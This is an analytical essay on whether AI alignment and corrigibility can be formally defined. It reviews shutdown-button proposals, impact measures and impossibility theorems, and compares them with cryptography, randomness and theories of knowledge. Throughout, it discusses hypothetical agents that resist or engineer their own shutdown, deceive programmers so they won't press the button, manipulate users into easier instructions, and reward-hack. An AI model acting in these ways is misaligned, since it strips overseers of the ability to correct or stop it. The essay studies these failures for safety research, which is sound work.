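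Looking only at irreversible changes doesn't help, because every action is physically irreversible. A measure that protects vases but ignores air currents relies on a judgement about what matters to people. Designers can make this judgement without noticing, for instance by simulating a room with vases but no air.

In the discussion, another researcher objected that Armstrong's counterexamples depend on considering every possible utility function. The researcher noted that computer scientists often get decent results on the cases that come up, despite many theorems showing that no method works in all cases, and argued that an AI that has learned how the world is organized probably wouldn't consider a utility function about yellow lights reasonable. Armstrong replied that this was his point, since somebody still has to define "reasonable". The researcher answered that people could reason about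 this informally and still be justifiably confident of a good outcome, though not confident enough to put the risk of failure below one in a billion.

A second objection is that a measure can be based on what the agent remains able to achieve instead of on utility itself. Attainable utility preservation does this with a set of arbitrary goals. Turning on a yellow light hardly affects the agent's ability to pursue most goals, whereas a nuclear war would ruin nearly all of them. Averaging over many goals can therefore distinguish the light from the war without anyone stating a preference between them. People still have to choose which features of the world the goals can refer to, but this seems to require much less human judgement than Armstrong's argument suggests.

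Even if Armstrong is right, his argument doesn't show that low impact can't be defined. He considers the human part much harder than the rest of the problem, but strictly easier than defining everything people value. People who disagree about politics and morality would still agree that a low-impact robot should avoid breaking the vases and can ignore the air currents.

He does identify a real difference between alignment and cryptography. A good encryption scheme hides every fact about a message, so nobody has to list the important ones. But a useful agent has to change something, so a definition of low impact has to specify which changes matter.

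The failures may not all share this cause. Missing preferences explain the chemical plant that chose toxic waste because there was less of it. They don't explain the runaway machinery or Harms's burning house, which both came from a subtracted term. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment*, a set of conference slides, Nayebi (2025) argues that the earlier proposals failed because they all combined everything into a single utility function. A large enough task reward can then outweigh any finite penalty, and a robot unsure what people want might drug them so that they report being satisfied. Thornley blames complete preferences, and Holtman blames a conditional probability. These diagnoses suggest different repairs, all of them formal. If the failures have several causes, no single fix will be enough, but we also have less reason to suspect one cause that nobody can remove.

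### Does goal-directed reasoning work against correction?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the difficulty comes from planning itself, because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to protect that goal. An AI that wants as many titanium cubes as possible expects more cubes if the future contains agents that want them, so it has a reason to remain one of those agents. Developers might train an AI to accept changes to its goals, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this would last as the AI became smarter. They say it is hard to "injure" an AI's ability to steer towards its goals, just as it is hard to injure its probabilities, presumably because the rest of the system would tend to correct the damage.

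Yudkowsky and Soares now regard the shutdown button as one case of the broader problem of making an AI accept one more yes-or-no answer from people about what it should want. Such an AI could remove the machinery that updates its goals, or manipulate people into giving answers that are easy to satisfy. It could also predict where all the future answers would lead and stop listening, as in the problem of fully updated deference. If a natural design avoided all three failures, they would hope to find a simple version of it in toy models. They had trouble with toy models, so they expect trouble with real systems.

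This argument is only as convincing as the assumption that capable AI systems will reason like expected utility maximizers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) challenges the usual reason for assuming this, which is that other agents could exploit any system that reasoned differently. Suppose an agent prefers a holiday with a good hotel to the same holiday with a worse one, but has no preference between either holiday and a bicycle. It might swap the better holiday for the bicycle, then the bicycle for the worse holiday, and end up with something it likes less than what it started with. But an agent can have gaps in its preferences and still avoid such losses if it never accepts an option that is worse than one it has already given up.

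Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that many utility functions are too hard to maximize exactly with any realistic amount of computation. Almost any behaviour, including doing nothing, also maximizes some utility function, so the theory predicts little about an AI without some assumption about its goals.

That weakens the case that corrigibility is unnatural, but nobody has yet turned an agent with gaps in its preferences into a corrigible one. One of Thornley's neutral agents can still have a reason to build an arm that presses the agent's shutdown button.

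A property can be easy to define even if it is hard to build. Virtual black-box obfuscation had a clear definition, but no method could meet it for every program. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a definition of corrigibility because they expected it to be hard to build. They compare training for corrigibility without a definition to teaching addition from a few sums, such as 2 + 7 = 9, when the teacher doesn't know the general rule. The teacher wouldn't know which other examples to include or how to test whether the student had understood.

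### Searching for harms that nobody listed

Another argument is that giving a strong optimizer a list of harms to avoid does not make it safe. The optimizer searches for the highest-scoring plan that avoids the listed harms, and that plan may do some other harm. If the designers block that plan, the optimizer chooses the next-best one, which may also be harmful.

The argument depends on whether the agent benefits from harm that its designers failed to list. Suppose one plan in a thousand does such harm. The table shows the chance that the agent's best plan is one of these.

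| Plans the agent compares | If the harm always raises the score above that of safe plans | If the harm doesn't affect the score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.1% |

If a harm is a shortcut to a higher score, a better search makes the agent more dangerous, and a nearly complete list gives little protection. A better search makes no difference to harms unrelated to the score. Many harms are probably shortcuts, since deceiving people, taking their resources and ignoring their safety make other goals easier to reach.

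*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) treats a similar question more generally. It models designers who test an agent against an imperfect, simplified version of their values. For each of three frameworks, it gives necessary and sufficient conditions for an agent with catastrophic values to pass the test. These conditions depend on the true values and on the test's accuracy, so in these models an imperfect encoding does not always let such an agent pass.

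Cryptographers also face opponents who search for whatever they forgot. They stopped listing attacks and defined secrecy against every attacker with realistic computing power. The argument from search is therefore strong against lists and patches but much weaker against a definition that covers every plan. But a definition of the form "no plan does harm" requires a definition of harm.

### Can anyone specify harm completely?

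Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove that this is impossible. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless. Its entropy, H(O), measures how uncertain one is about whether a randomly chosen situation is harmful. The mutual information between O and a specification measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that

mutual information between O and the specification < H(O)

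so some uncertainty always remains.

The proof sketch is by contradiction. Harm is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks, but a complete specification would lack nothing.

But the first step doesn't follow. Whether a number is even doesn't depend on any computer program, yet a one-line program can determine this for every whole number. If "external" just means independent of the specification, it doesn't imply that any information is missing. If it means that information is missing, the proof assumes its conclusion.

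Young also proposes measuring H(O) by how much people disagree about what is harmful. In one example, 1,000 cases of medical triage have an entropy of 0.8 bits, and a system's predictions capture 0.4 of those bits. But entropy and disagreement are different. If everyone agrees about every case and half the cases are harmful, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question, and a rule that labels every case correctly captures all of it.

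Young conjectures that no formal system can guarantee alignment with a concept as ambiguous as harm. A triage system told to minimize harm, for example, may have to choose between treating one patient with severe injuries and five with moderate ones. Some people would call it less harmful to save the severe case, others to treat the five, and no specification can agree with both groups. The conjecture seems right if alignment means agreeing with everybody. However, designers could still choose one meaning of harm and define it precisely.

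Großmann calls this choice of target the normative problem, and separates it from the epistemic problem of finding out what people want and what actions will cause, and from the dynamic problem of a target that changes. Once designers have specified a target, they can in principle test whether a system is aligned with it.

Young's claim is also much broader than one about shutdown, because it covers every kind of harm in every domain. Young suggests that physical harms may be easier to specify than psychological ones, and concedes that people could challenge the proof's assumptions about formal systems and external reference.

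### Are preferences the wrong thing to formalize?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize a narrower idea, that human values are preferences an AI should learn and satisfy. They give several reasons why the usual mathematics can't represent what people care about.

Most AI training uses a reward that depends only on the present state and action. If you give a friend £10, you may be keeping a promise or making a gift, but a reward based only on the present payment must be the same in both cases. Designers can add "made a promise" to the description of the state, but they have to think of it first. A utility function over whole histories can distinguish the two cases, but behaviour alone can't show which function a person has. Somebody who buys ten apples and then two oranges may prefer apples, or may value exactly that sequence of purchases and nothing else.

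Some values also have no common scale. A person might have to choose between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. They may neither prefer one country nor consider the two equally good, but a single utility function has to rank one higher or give them equal value. And a system that has only a record of someone's choices may generalize badly to new options, because the record doesn't include whether they chose for the sake of honesty, health or beauty.

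Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer most of these problems with other formal tools. Temporal logics can express promises, and rewards with several separate components can leave some options unranked. They propose modelling a decision in three steps: evaluate the options by several standards, combine the results where the person would be willing to combine them, and then decide. They would have the people affected negotiate standards suited to an AI's role, such as those of a good assistant, and would align the AI with those standards rather than with anybody's preferences.

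They also describe a failure and repair of the kind that formal definitions go through in cryptography. If an assistant's reward depends on its current instruction and it maximizes its total reward over time, it has a reason to talk its user into giving easier instructions. The repair extends Thornley's idea by having the assistant rank outcomes only within a fixed schedule of instructions, with no preference between different schedules.

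The paper doesn't claim a decisive argument for any one thesis. If its criticisms are right, they count against one mathematical object, the single utility function over everything a person values. It also warns that any representation of preferences must trade expressiveness against practicality. A complete list of comparisons between possible futures would be very expressive, but far too long to write down and of little help in a new situation.

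The standards for an AI's role, such as that of an assistant, give some support to the view that alignment resists formal definition. A good assistant has to be helpful and honest, and these words both describe and evaluate behavior in ways that people have trouble spelling out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models may learn such concepts approximately from human writing. If designers rely on that, part of the definition is a trained model rather than a formula, and nobody can prove that the model has learned the concept correctly.

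*The Specification Trap* reaches a stronger conclusion by also drawing on the gap between "is" and "ought". It argues that data about how people behave can't by itself establish how an AI ought to behave, and that because human values conflict, no consistent formal object can represent them completely. But the paper argues only against specifications that stay fixed.

### The cost of agreeing on many values

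Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves a result about how much communication alignment requires. The model has N agents, both people and AIs, and M objectives, each a function that scores every possible state of the world between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, for every objective, their expected scores probably differ by no more than a small amount ε.

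Nayebi proves that, for some objectives and beliefs, any method of communicating needs at least a constant multiple of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits, even if all the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. He concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable.

The formula itself is less alarming. With one person, one AI, five values and a tolerance of 1%, it comes to about 133 times the unknown constant. With 5,000 values, it comes to about 133,000 times that constant. The communication required grows in proportion to the number of values, and a computer could easily handle this increase. It becomes unmanageable only if the number of values is astronomical, for instance if people need a separate value for every possible state of the world. A world with just 50 yes-or-no features has about 10¹⁵ states. The theorem doesn't address whether human values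 are like that, which is an open question about people.

The bound also describes a worst case, since it is proved only for some sets of objectives and beliefs. Nayebi gives an algorithm by which perfectly rational agents always reach agreement, although the resources it needs grow with the number of states.

Agents with limited computing power do much worse. If two agents disagree only about a one-in-a-million event, an agent that learns by sampling needs about a million samples to notice. Rare disasters are therefore easy to miss, and Nayebi calls reward hacking "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. He also calculates that two limited agents imitating perfect reasoners might need more steps to agree on a single value than there are atoms in the universe, even with a tolerance of one half. But this figure comes from an upper limit on one method's running time, so it doesn't show that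 every method must be that slow.

These results concern how hard it is to reach agreement about objectives that the framework already defines as mathematical functions, so they cannot show that values resist definition. Nayebi himself is hopeful, and concludes that designers should choose a few objectives that most people can accept. He offers his five ranked goals for corrigibility as an example, though he accepts that gaps in the training data and the evaluation still leave a risk of reward hacking.

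Other impossibility claims concern prediction. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* summarizes a paper arguing that any AI with general intelligence will inevitably explore behaviours nobody planned for, so perfect, guaranteed alignment is impossible. But unpredictable systems can still have guaranteed properties. Nobody can predict every move of a strong chess program, yet its programmers can prove that it makes only legal ones. Unpredictability alone doesn't settle whether safety is enough like legality to be proved in the same way.

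### The long search for a definition of knowledge

Philosophers have had a similar experience trying to define knowledge. Many once thought that knowledge is true belief with good justification. In 1963, Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with two counterexamples. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so he concludes that the person who gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge.

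An obvious repair is to require that the belief not rest on anything false, since Smith relied on the false belief that Jones would get the job. Later philosophers imagined a driver who looks at a real barn and believes that it is a barn. The other apparent barns nearby are painted fronts, which would have fooled the driver just as easily. The driver hasn't relied on any false premise, yet many philosophers deny that the driver knows it is a barn. Others tried requiring a suitable causal connection to the facts, or requiring that the person would not have held the belief if it were false, but critics found counterexamples to these conditions too.

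In 1994, Linda Zagzebski explained why this kept happening, and gave a recipe for making new counterexamples:

1. Take a belief that meets the proposed condition for justification but is false through bad luck.
2. Add a piece of good luck that makes the belief true after all.

In one of her cases, Mary sees a man in the living room and believes that her husband is sitting there. The man is her husband's brother, whom she had no reason to expect. Her belief is still true, because her husband is sitting elsewhere in the room, out of sight. The recipe works against any condition that a false belief could meet. It doesn't work if the condition guarantees truth, so it rules out many definitions but not all of them.

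Timothy Williamson went further in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), concluding that knowledge can't be broken down into belief, truth and some further ingredient. He pointed out that everything red is coloured, but nobody can say what to add to "coloured" to get "red" without mentioning red. The same may be true of knowledge and true belief. Williamson still developed precise, partly mathematical theories about knowledge. So a concept can lack a definition in simpler terms and yet obey principles that people can state and use in proofs.

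A definition of safety also has an easier task than an analysis of knowledge, which is supposed to match the ordinary concept in every case. Engineers could still use a definition that rejected half of all safe designs, as long as it rejected every unsafe design and accepted some useful ones.

Alignment has recipes for counterexamples too, but each works only against certain criteria.

| Criterion | Recipe for a counterexample |
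|---|---|
| Treats all utility functions alike | Pick a utility function that cares only about what the agent was supposed to change |
| Limits what the agent itself could do | Have the agent build a helper that it can't command |
| Values a shutdown by what the agent expects if nobody presses the button | Have the agent arrange a press whenever it gets bad news |

Each recipe exploits a particular feature of a definition and fails without that feature. Counterfactual versions of the correction term largely block the third recipe, but nobody has a general way to block the second.

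A recipe for counterexamples that worked against every criterion would have to exploit something that no criterion can avoid, as Zagzebski's exploits the gap between justification and truth. The most likely candidate is a gap between what a formula measures and what people want. Where people want conflicting things, as in the triage case, every formula will conflict with what somebody wants. But nobody has shown that a gap must remain for a narrow property that people largely agree about, such as leaving a shutdown button alone.

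## What is the case that the definitions are only immature?

People who think the definitions are only immature argue that first attempts to define a difficult notion usually fail, even if a good definition exists. They also argue that the failures in alignment have shown researchers what to change, and that so few people have worked on the problem that success by now would be surprising.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a good definition of safe shutdown exists, and that if one does, each attempt still has a 90% chance of missing it. One failed attempt lowers the chance that a definition exists to about 47%, five lower it to 37%, and fifty to about 0.5%. These figures are invented and treat every attempt as independent, but several variations on one design by the same few people should count for less. How strongly the failures count against a definition therefore depends on how often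 early attempts fail even when a notion is definable, and on how many serious attempts people have made. The argument that the definitions are only immature can at best leave the question open, because no number of failures can raise the probability that a definition exists.

### Fifty years of defining randomness

Cryptographers' early definitions often failed, and Rogaway expects this of any complicated definition. Cryptography could be unusual, but the attempt to define a random sequence is a good example from another field. *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* (Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, 2009) describes that attempt in detail.

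In 1919, the applied mathematician Richard von Mises asked what makes one particular endless sequence of coin tosses random. Its probability doesn't help, because every sequence of fair tosses is as unlikely as every other. He proposed two conditions:

- The share of heads approaches a fixed limit, which is one half for a fair coin.
- The share approaches the same limit in any endless series of tosses that a selection rule picks out. A selection rule decides whether to pick a toss by looking only at earlier tosses.

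The sequence H T H T H T… meets the first condition but not the second, because a rule that picks every other toss, starting with the first, gets only heads. A gambler could use that rule to win every bet, and von Mises wanted random sequences to rule out any such betting system.

Taken literally, this definition excludes every sequence, because for any sequence some rule picks only the heads, even if nobody could find that rule. Three other researchers, including the philosopher Karl Popper, suggested allowing only rules based on a fixed pattern in the last few tosses. But a simple procedure can generate sequences that meet the definition under those rules, and von Mises would not call a predictable sequence random. In 1936, Abraham Wald found a restriction that satisfied von Mises, which was to allow only the rules on some chosen list. For any such list, even an infinitely long one, there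 are sequences that meet both conditions, and the rules that people can write down in a given logical system form such a list.

Wald's method for constructing these sequences also shows what was still wrong. With the single rule "pick every toss that follows a head", the method makes the picked tosses alternate between heads and tails, starting with heads, and does the same for the other tosses. The result is H H T T H H T T… The rule gives no advantage, but tails never outnumber heads, because both groups start with heads. Adding more rules doesn't fix this. With a real coin, the chance that heads never fall behind is about 8% over 100 tosses and 0.8% over 10,000, and it approaches zero as the tosses continue.

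Jean Ville announced in 1936 that every list of rules has counterexamples like this. Maurice Fréchet published the counterexample about heads in 1938, and Ville's proofs appeared in a book in 1939. Selection rules miss the flaw because they test only frequencies. If heads lead by 1,000 after a million tosses, their share is 50.05%, and it can still approach one half as the tosses continue.

Ville replaced the rules with betting strategies, which let a gambler vary the stake but never bet more than they have. At fair odds, the gambler's money m after a series of tosses x satisfies

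m(x) = (m(x, then heads) + m(x, then tails)) / 2

Ville called such a function a martingale. For example, a gambler who starts with 1 unit and always bets 1 unit on heads has 1 unit plus the lead of heads over tails. If heads never fall behind and their lead grows without limit, the gambler never goes broke and wins without limit. Ville showed that for any property with probability zero, a single strategy wins without limit against every sequence with that property.

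The counterexample therefore came with a repair for the flaw it exposed, but hardly anybody adopted it. Von Mises accepted the theorem, saw no reason to change his definition, and admitted that he didn't understand Ville's alternative. Wald complained that critics had once objected to the definition for excluding some sequences and now objected that it didn't exclude enough. He improvised a stronger version in reply, which nobody pursued. When restricted to rules that a computer can follow, that version accepts exactly the same sequences as the definition Per Martin-Löf published three decades later. Meanwhile, Andrei Kolmogorov's axioms had made it possible to study probability without defining randomness, and most mathematicians lost interest in defining it.

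Mathematicians returned to the question of how to define randomness in the 1960s, using a precise theory of computation that logicians had developed for other purposes. In 1965, Kolmogorov defined the complexity of a string as the length of the shortest program that produces it, and suggested that the most complex strings are random. Martin-Löf tried to extend this to infinite sequences by requiring every initial segment to be within a fixed amount of the maximum complexity, but he found that no sequence meets this condition.

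His 1966 definition uses tests instead. A test is a program that takes any small percentage and lists opening patterns, such that at most that percentage of all sequences begin with one of them. At 1%, one test might list H T H T H T H, which begins one sequence in 128, and at 0.1% it might list ten alternating tosses. A sequence fails the test if it begins with a listed pattern at every percentage. A sequence is random if it fails no test. Under this definition, almost all sequences are random, and predictable sequences are not.

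Other definitions then turned out to accept the same sequences:

| Idea | A sequence is random if | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality | It fails no test | Martin-Löf, 1966 |
| Betting | No strategy of a certain kind wins without limit | Claus-Peter Schnorr, about 1970 |
| Complexity | No opening stretch has a description much shorter than itself, in a restricted programming language | Leonid Levin and Schnorr, early 1970s; Gregory Chaitin, 1975 |

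Not all of this agreement is independent, since Schnorr started from Martin-Löf's lecture notes. But Levin and Schnorr found their complexity versions separately, and Chaitin proposed his as a new definition before Schnorr, the paper's referee, told him it was equivalent to Martin-Löf's. As with the two definitions of secrecy, the agreement is some evidence that the definitions describe a real property.

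Schnorr thought Martin-Löf's definition excluded too many sequences. He proposed a weaker definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* quotes his claim that it is the right one for sequences that behave randomly under every effective procedure. *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness* (2016) rejects all such claims in the literature and argues that we shouldn't judge a definition by whether it captures the intuitive idea of randomness. Mathematicians therefore have several precise, closely related definitions but don't agree that any one of them is correct. A similar outcome could be good enough for alignment if each of the rival definitions ruled out unsafe designs.

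### What did the alignment failures locate?

Ville's counterexample was useful because it showed which part of the definition to replace, as Rackoff's did for key exchange. Some alignment failures have been about as specific. One agent broke a hundred vases for the same penalty as breaking one, because the penalty ignored the amount of irreversible damage. Another arranged its own shutdown whenever a coin landed tails, because the definition used an expectation conditioned on nobody pressing the shutdown button. In Harms's burning house example, the fault was a subtracted term in which people's actions always match their values. In each case, changing the faulty part removed all or most of the failure, at least in the example that had revealed it.

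Other failures had a clear cause but no obvious repair. The subtracted term that caused the runaway machinery also makes the agent indifferent, so deleting it restores the motive to interfere with the button. Armstrong's helper example shows that a penalty on the agent's abilities needs a way to determine when another robot's actions count as the agent's own. Researchers can see from this what kind of concept is missing, but nobody has supplied it, whereas Ville supplied the one missing in his case.

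The least informative failures mainly confirmed that something was wrong. Many ideas from Yudkowsky and Soares's workshops only reintroduced the familiar motives to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button. Tests of language models trained to have no preference about when they are shut down don't show which of Thornley's conditions the models violate.

Researchers also disagree about what went wrong with the 2015 shutdown design. Holtman, Thornley and Nayebi each blame a different part of it. Harms told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that the design failed because the agent still cared about its task, and that almost any task gives an agent a reason to resist correction.

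Harms would therefore make corrigibility the agent's only goal, and expects ordinary usefulness to follow. Suppose a hungry person tells a perfectly corrigible AI, "I made a mistake when I built you. I wanted an AI that is corrigible and also orders me lunch." Ordering lunch would help the person correct the mistake, so the AI orders it. The example is an intuition, not a proof, and Harms's attempt to turn the underlying idea into a formula led to the burning house.

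These four explanations could all be partly right, since changing any one of several parts of a design might prevent a given failure. But no published design has used one of them to remove all the known failures. Researchers have learned much more from these failures about particular formulas than about what a successful definition would look like.

### How many people have tried?

Harms said in the interview, recorded in October 2025, that "we basically don't have a corrigibility person". According to the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, Harms thinks effectively nobody works on corrigibility full time. Harms says this is because people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute read its 2015 paper as showing that the problem was very hard and moved on, while most others ignored it as one of the institute's odd ideas. Harms also searched the literature and found no work on corrigibility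 as a single underlying goal. This is a narrower subject than shutdown, which Thornley and others were studying at the time.

Available counts also suggest that few people work on formal definitions, though none measures this directly. According to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, about 620 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025. The closest category to formal definitions is agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems. Its three active organizations have eight people in total, or about 1.3% of the field. The same analysis lists the institute's own group of ten as having closed in 2024.

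These small numbers are rough. The analysis counts five people at Dovetail Research, one of the three organizations, but a member of the group commented under *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* that the group had averaged two that year. Some of the eight may not work on safety definitions. But an academic researcher objected that the analysis also leaves out many people outside dedicated safety organizations. For instance, it has no entry for Thornley or Nayebi, who produced two of the three newest criteria.

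The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* links six research programmes to the difficulty of making an AI corrigible and 24 to the difficulty of specifying human values. Some of the six may have nothing to do with formal definitions, and the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry.

Provable security is a far larger field than formal work on shutdown. By 2004, when it was 22 years old, Rogaway referred to "literally thousands of papers", and roughly half the papers at cryptography's leading conferences belonged to that tradition. Formal work on shutdown began 16 years ago with Armstrong's indifference paper, so the two subjects differ much more in the amount of work than in age. People also check results more closely in provable security. Two teams broke the NSA's encryption mode within a day or so, while the flaw in Harms's formula went unnoticed for about a year.

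The comparison only weakly supports the immaturity reading, because most of those thousands of papers came after a good definition and partly resulted from it. Goldwasser and Micali defined secrecy in one paper, and Martin-Löf found his definition less than two years after he first heard of Kolmogorov's ideas. A few people can evidently produce a good definition of a difficult notion, so the small size of the alignment research community only partly explains the lack of one. But both definitions built on earlier work, and Martin-Löf had the theory of computation, which von Mises lacked in 1919. Defining alignment may require a new idea of that kind, and more attempts with the existing tools might not produce it.

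Even some work that needs few resources remains undone. In the interview, Harms proposed writing short scenarios that describe how a corrigible agent would behave and scoring AI models on them, and a single researcher could do this. Harms also proposed explaining corrigibility to ordinary people and checking whether they agree about what a corrigible agent would do in new situations. If even careful people gave very different answers, Harms would take that as evidence that corrigibility is not a single coherent concept.

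### Is cryptography a fair comparison?

An objection to the comparison may count against the claim that alignment can be defined, or against the separate claim that researchers will define it before they need the definition.

One objection is that people remember the notions that somebody eventually defined and forget the rest. Rogaway's standard adds to this bias, since he thinks "definitions are best evaluated retrospectively", by how many people use them and what they do with them. A list of good definitions, judged that way, will contain only those that people went on to use. Nobody seems to have compiled a list of difficult notions that includes the failures. Knowledge, which philosophers have long tried to define, would probably be among them.

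This objection undermines any confident claim that alignment can be defined, but it doesn't make the failures stronger evidence that alignment can't be defined. The 90% failure rate in the arithmetic above applies only to notions that do have a good definition, so successful cases are the right ones for estimating it. (The estimate may still be too high if historians prefer cases with dramatic failures.) The 50% starting point represents the share of difficult notions that have a good definition at all, and successful cases can't show what that share is.

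Cryptographers also have more freedom to choose their task. After proving that virtual black-box obfuscation is impossible in general, they moved to a weaker definition and found uses for it. Alignment researchers can narrow their task too, from defining all human values to defining how an AI should respond to a shutdown button, but whether the narrower property is enough to keep people safe isn't up to them.

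It also helps cryptographers that they can limit what the attacker sees and computes, then cover every strategy within those limits. They can even exaggerate the attacker's abilities. The standard definition for block ciphers, which scramble data in fixed-size chunks, lets the attacker request the encryption of any chunks it chooses. Rogaway concedes that this may seem unrealistic, but defends it because real ciphers seem to meet the definition and because it leads to simple, provably secure designs.

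In alignment, the possible attacker is also the system that people want to use. Every restriction on it may make it less useful, and Armstrong's all-purpose definition of low impact left the agent able to do almost nothing. Nobody knows how to limit what an agent could persuade a person to approve, either. This objection bears on whether alignment can be defined, because a definition might have to depend on facts about human judgement that nobody can state precisely. It is weaker for a property such as obeying a shutdown command, which doesn't require the person to judge a complicated proposal.

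Cryptographic definitions also tend to acquire constructions and users, and Goldwasser and Micali's had a construction from the start. Rogaway advises researchers to look for problems that practitioners already have, and says a valuable definition needs a market. He learned this partly at IBM, where security staff cared about a system called Kerberos but couldn't explain to him what problem it solved. He assumed there was a real one, and it turned out to be the secure distribution of temporary keys. By contrast, he thinks a related goal that he and Bellare defined, in which two parties confirm that they have just spoken to each other, was nearly pointless. Knowing that the other party was present a moment ago doesn't help either of them continue the conversation safely.

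Most of the alignment criteria describe idealized agents, while developers mainly train language models. Researchers have only begun to connect the two, for example by training models not to prefer one shutdown time over another. But cryptography had a similar gap between theory and practice. Its early definitions were asymptotic. They described security as keys grow longer without limit, and gave no measure of how secure a key of a particular length was. Practitioners found this unhelpful, and for years they and the theorists attended separate conferences. Bellare and Rogaway helped close the gap by measuring how well an attacker with given resources can do against a particular scheme.

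A definition can succeed even if no one can construct an example of what it defines. No computer program can produce a sequence that meets Martin-Löf's definition of randomness, but mathematicians can still use the definition to prove things about such sequences, which is what they want it for. A lack of constructions and users therefore mainly delays a good definition, because researchers have less feedback and fewer colleagues. For alignment, though, a definition that no useful system could meet would have little practical value, even if it were correct.

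The last objection is that cryptographers could survive their mistakes. In the interview, Harms says that aeroplane engineers could study a crash and improve the next design, but if a superintelligent AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to try again. This matters a great deal for whether anybody will find a definition of alignment in time, but not for whether alignment can be defined. The history of randomness also matters for the question of timing, because the correct repair went largely unused for almost thirty years, though the delay did no harm.

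How serious the objection is depends on how people find the mistakes. Researchers discovered nearly all the failures in the alignment definitions on paper or in small simulations, at no risk to anybody, and with more scrutiny they would presumably find others just as safely. The web traffic protocols had a different kind of flaw, a timing difference that a proof's model left out. If an alignment proof leaves out something comparable, researchers may not discover it until a capable system is running.

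## Could the definitions be aimed at the wrong problem?

The resistance reading and the immaturity reading both depend on the assumption that researchers were trying to define the right thing. If safety doesn't require the properties they chose, their failure to define those properties is little evidence about whether anybody can define the ones it does require. Thorstad argues that stopping a catastrophe takes much less than meeting the published criteria. A separate objection is that the criteria describe utility maximizers, whereas developers train their models on examples and written principles.

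### Agents that nobody has asked to stop

Thorstad describes walking a dog that picks up something disgusting. The dog prefers to eat it if left alone, but once told to drop it, the dog prefers to obey and does. Thornley's First Theorem shows that an agent which prefers to keep running will try to prevent its shutdown, but nobody has asked the agent in the theorem to stop. The theorem therefore covers what the agent wants when left alone, and Thorstad thinks people care more about what it would do after being asked to stop.

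He extends Thornley's model with an earlier step in which a person can ask the agent to shut down. The request gives the agent new information. Suppose finishing its task is worth 100, shutting down is worth 20, and the agent estimates a 0.1% chance that carrying on will cause a disaster worth −10,000. Carrying on has an expected value of 0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 10,000 = 89.9, so the agent prefers to continue. If an urgent request raises its estimate of the risk to 2%, the expected value of carrying on falls to 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 10,000 = −102, and the agent prefers to shut down.

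The request also changes what tampering with the button means. Thornley's proof assumes that, other things being equal, the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered. An agent that gives some weight to people's wishes might well not care before the request, but afterwards it would have a reason to care, because tampering would defy whoever made the request.

Thorstad makes a similar complaint about the informal argument that almost any agent will seek survival because survival helps with almost any goal. He argues that an agent may have many goals, some of which conflict with survival, and that an existential catastrophe would ruin most goals that involve people. He concludes that nobody has yet shown that it is hard to build a competent agent that stops when its actions would lead to such a catastrophe.

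### What the agent does before the request

Thornley and Soares could reply that obeying requests isn't enough if the agent can influence whether anyone makes them. A dog that drops things whenever its owner tells it to still has a reason to eat them where its owner can't see. The simplest agent that Soares and colleagues analysed in 2015 would shut down if the programmers pressed the button, but it deceived them so that they wouldn't press it. Thorstad's own version of the problem forbids preventing requests in catastrophic cases, so he can't dismiss this behaviour as irrelevant.

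An agent that treats a shutdown request as a useful warning has less reason to suppress it. But it shuts down only because its utility function rates the disaster as bad. If its designers mistakenly gave the disaster a utility of 100 as well, carrying on is worth 100 however likely the disaster is, so the request doesn't change its decision. People especially need to be able to shut down an agent like this, as they do the robot with a sign error in Carey's assistance game.

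Thorstad anticipates this answer, and says that its supporters would have to defend the assumption that agents will be badly confused about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them. He notes that his dog doesn't always do what he wants, "but he will not eat me". It is fair to ask for this defense from anyone who uses the theorems to argue that catastrophe is likely. However, Thornley calls the shutdown problem an engineering problem about how we want artificial agents to behave, and engineers routinely design for failures they consider unlikely. Thorstad objects to such designs mainly because he thinks training an agent to have no preference about when it shuts down makes it much less useful. That objection concerns whether the protection is worth the lost usefulness, not whether anybody can define it.

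His narrower target also isn't obviously easier to define. A formal version would have to specify which actions lead to existential catastrophe, and the agent could be wrong about whether its own actions do. Designers could avoid both problems by having the agent obey every authorized request, but that requirement is close to the first of Thornley's original conditions.

### Do theorems about maximizers apply to trained models?

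Developers adjust a language model until it does well on its training examples, then hope that it behaves similarly elsewhere. They don't write a utility function for it. A 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár is meant to cover agents trained in roughly this way. As Thorstad explains it, they assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. The agent might then meet a new situation, where it can either shut down or go to one of nine states that it can keep returning to. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutting down with the reward for one of the nine states produces a function that fits the training just as well, but a patient agent that has learned it will keep running. Nine such swaps are possible, so the chance that the agent favours shutdown is at most one in ten.

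Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if albino snakes never appeared in its training, because it has learned something about theft. A model could likewise learn something general about shutdown requests. This objection to the theorem seems right, but it does not establish what current models have learned.

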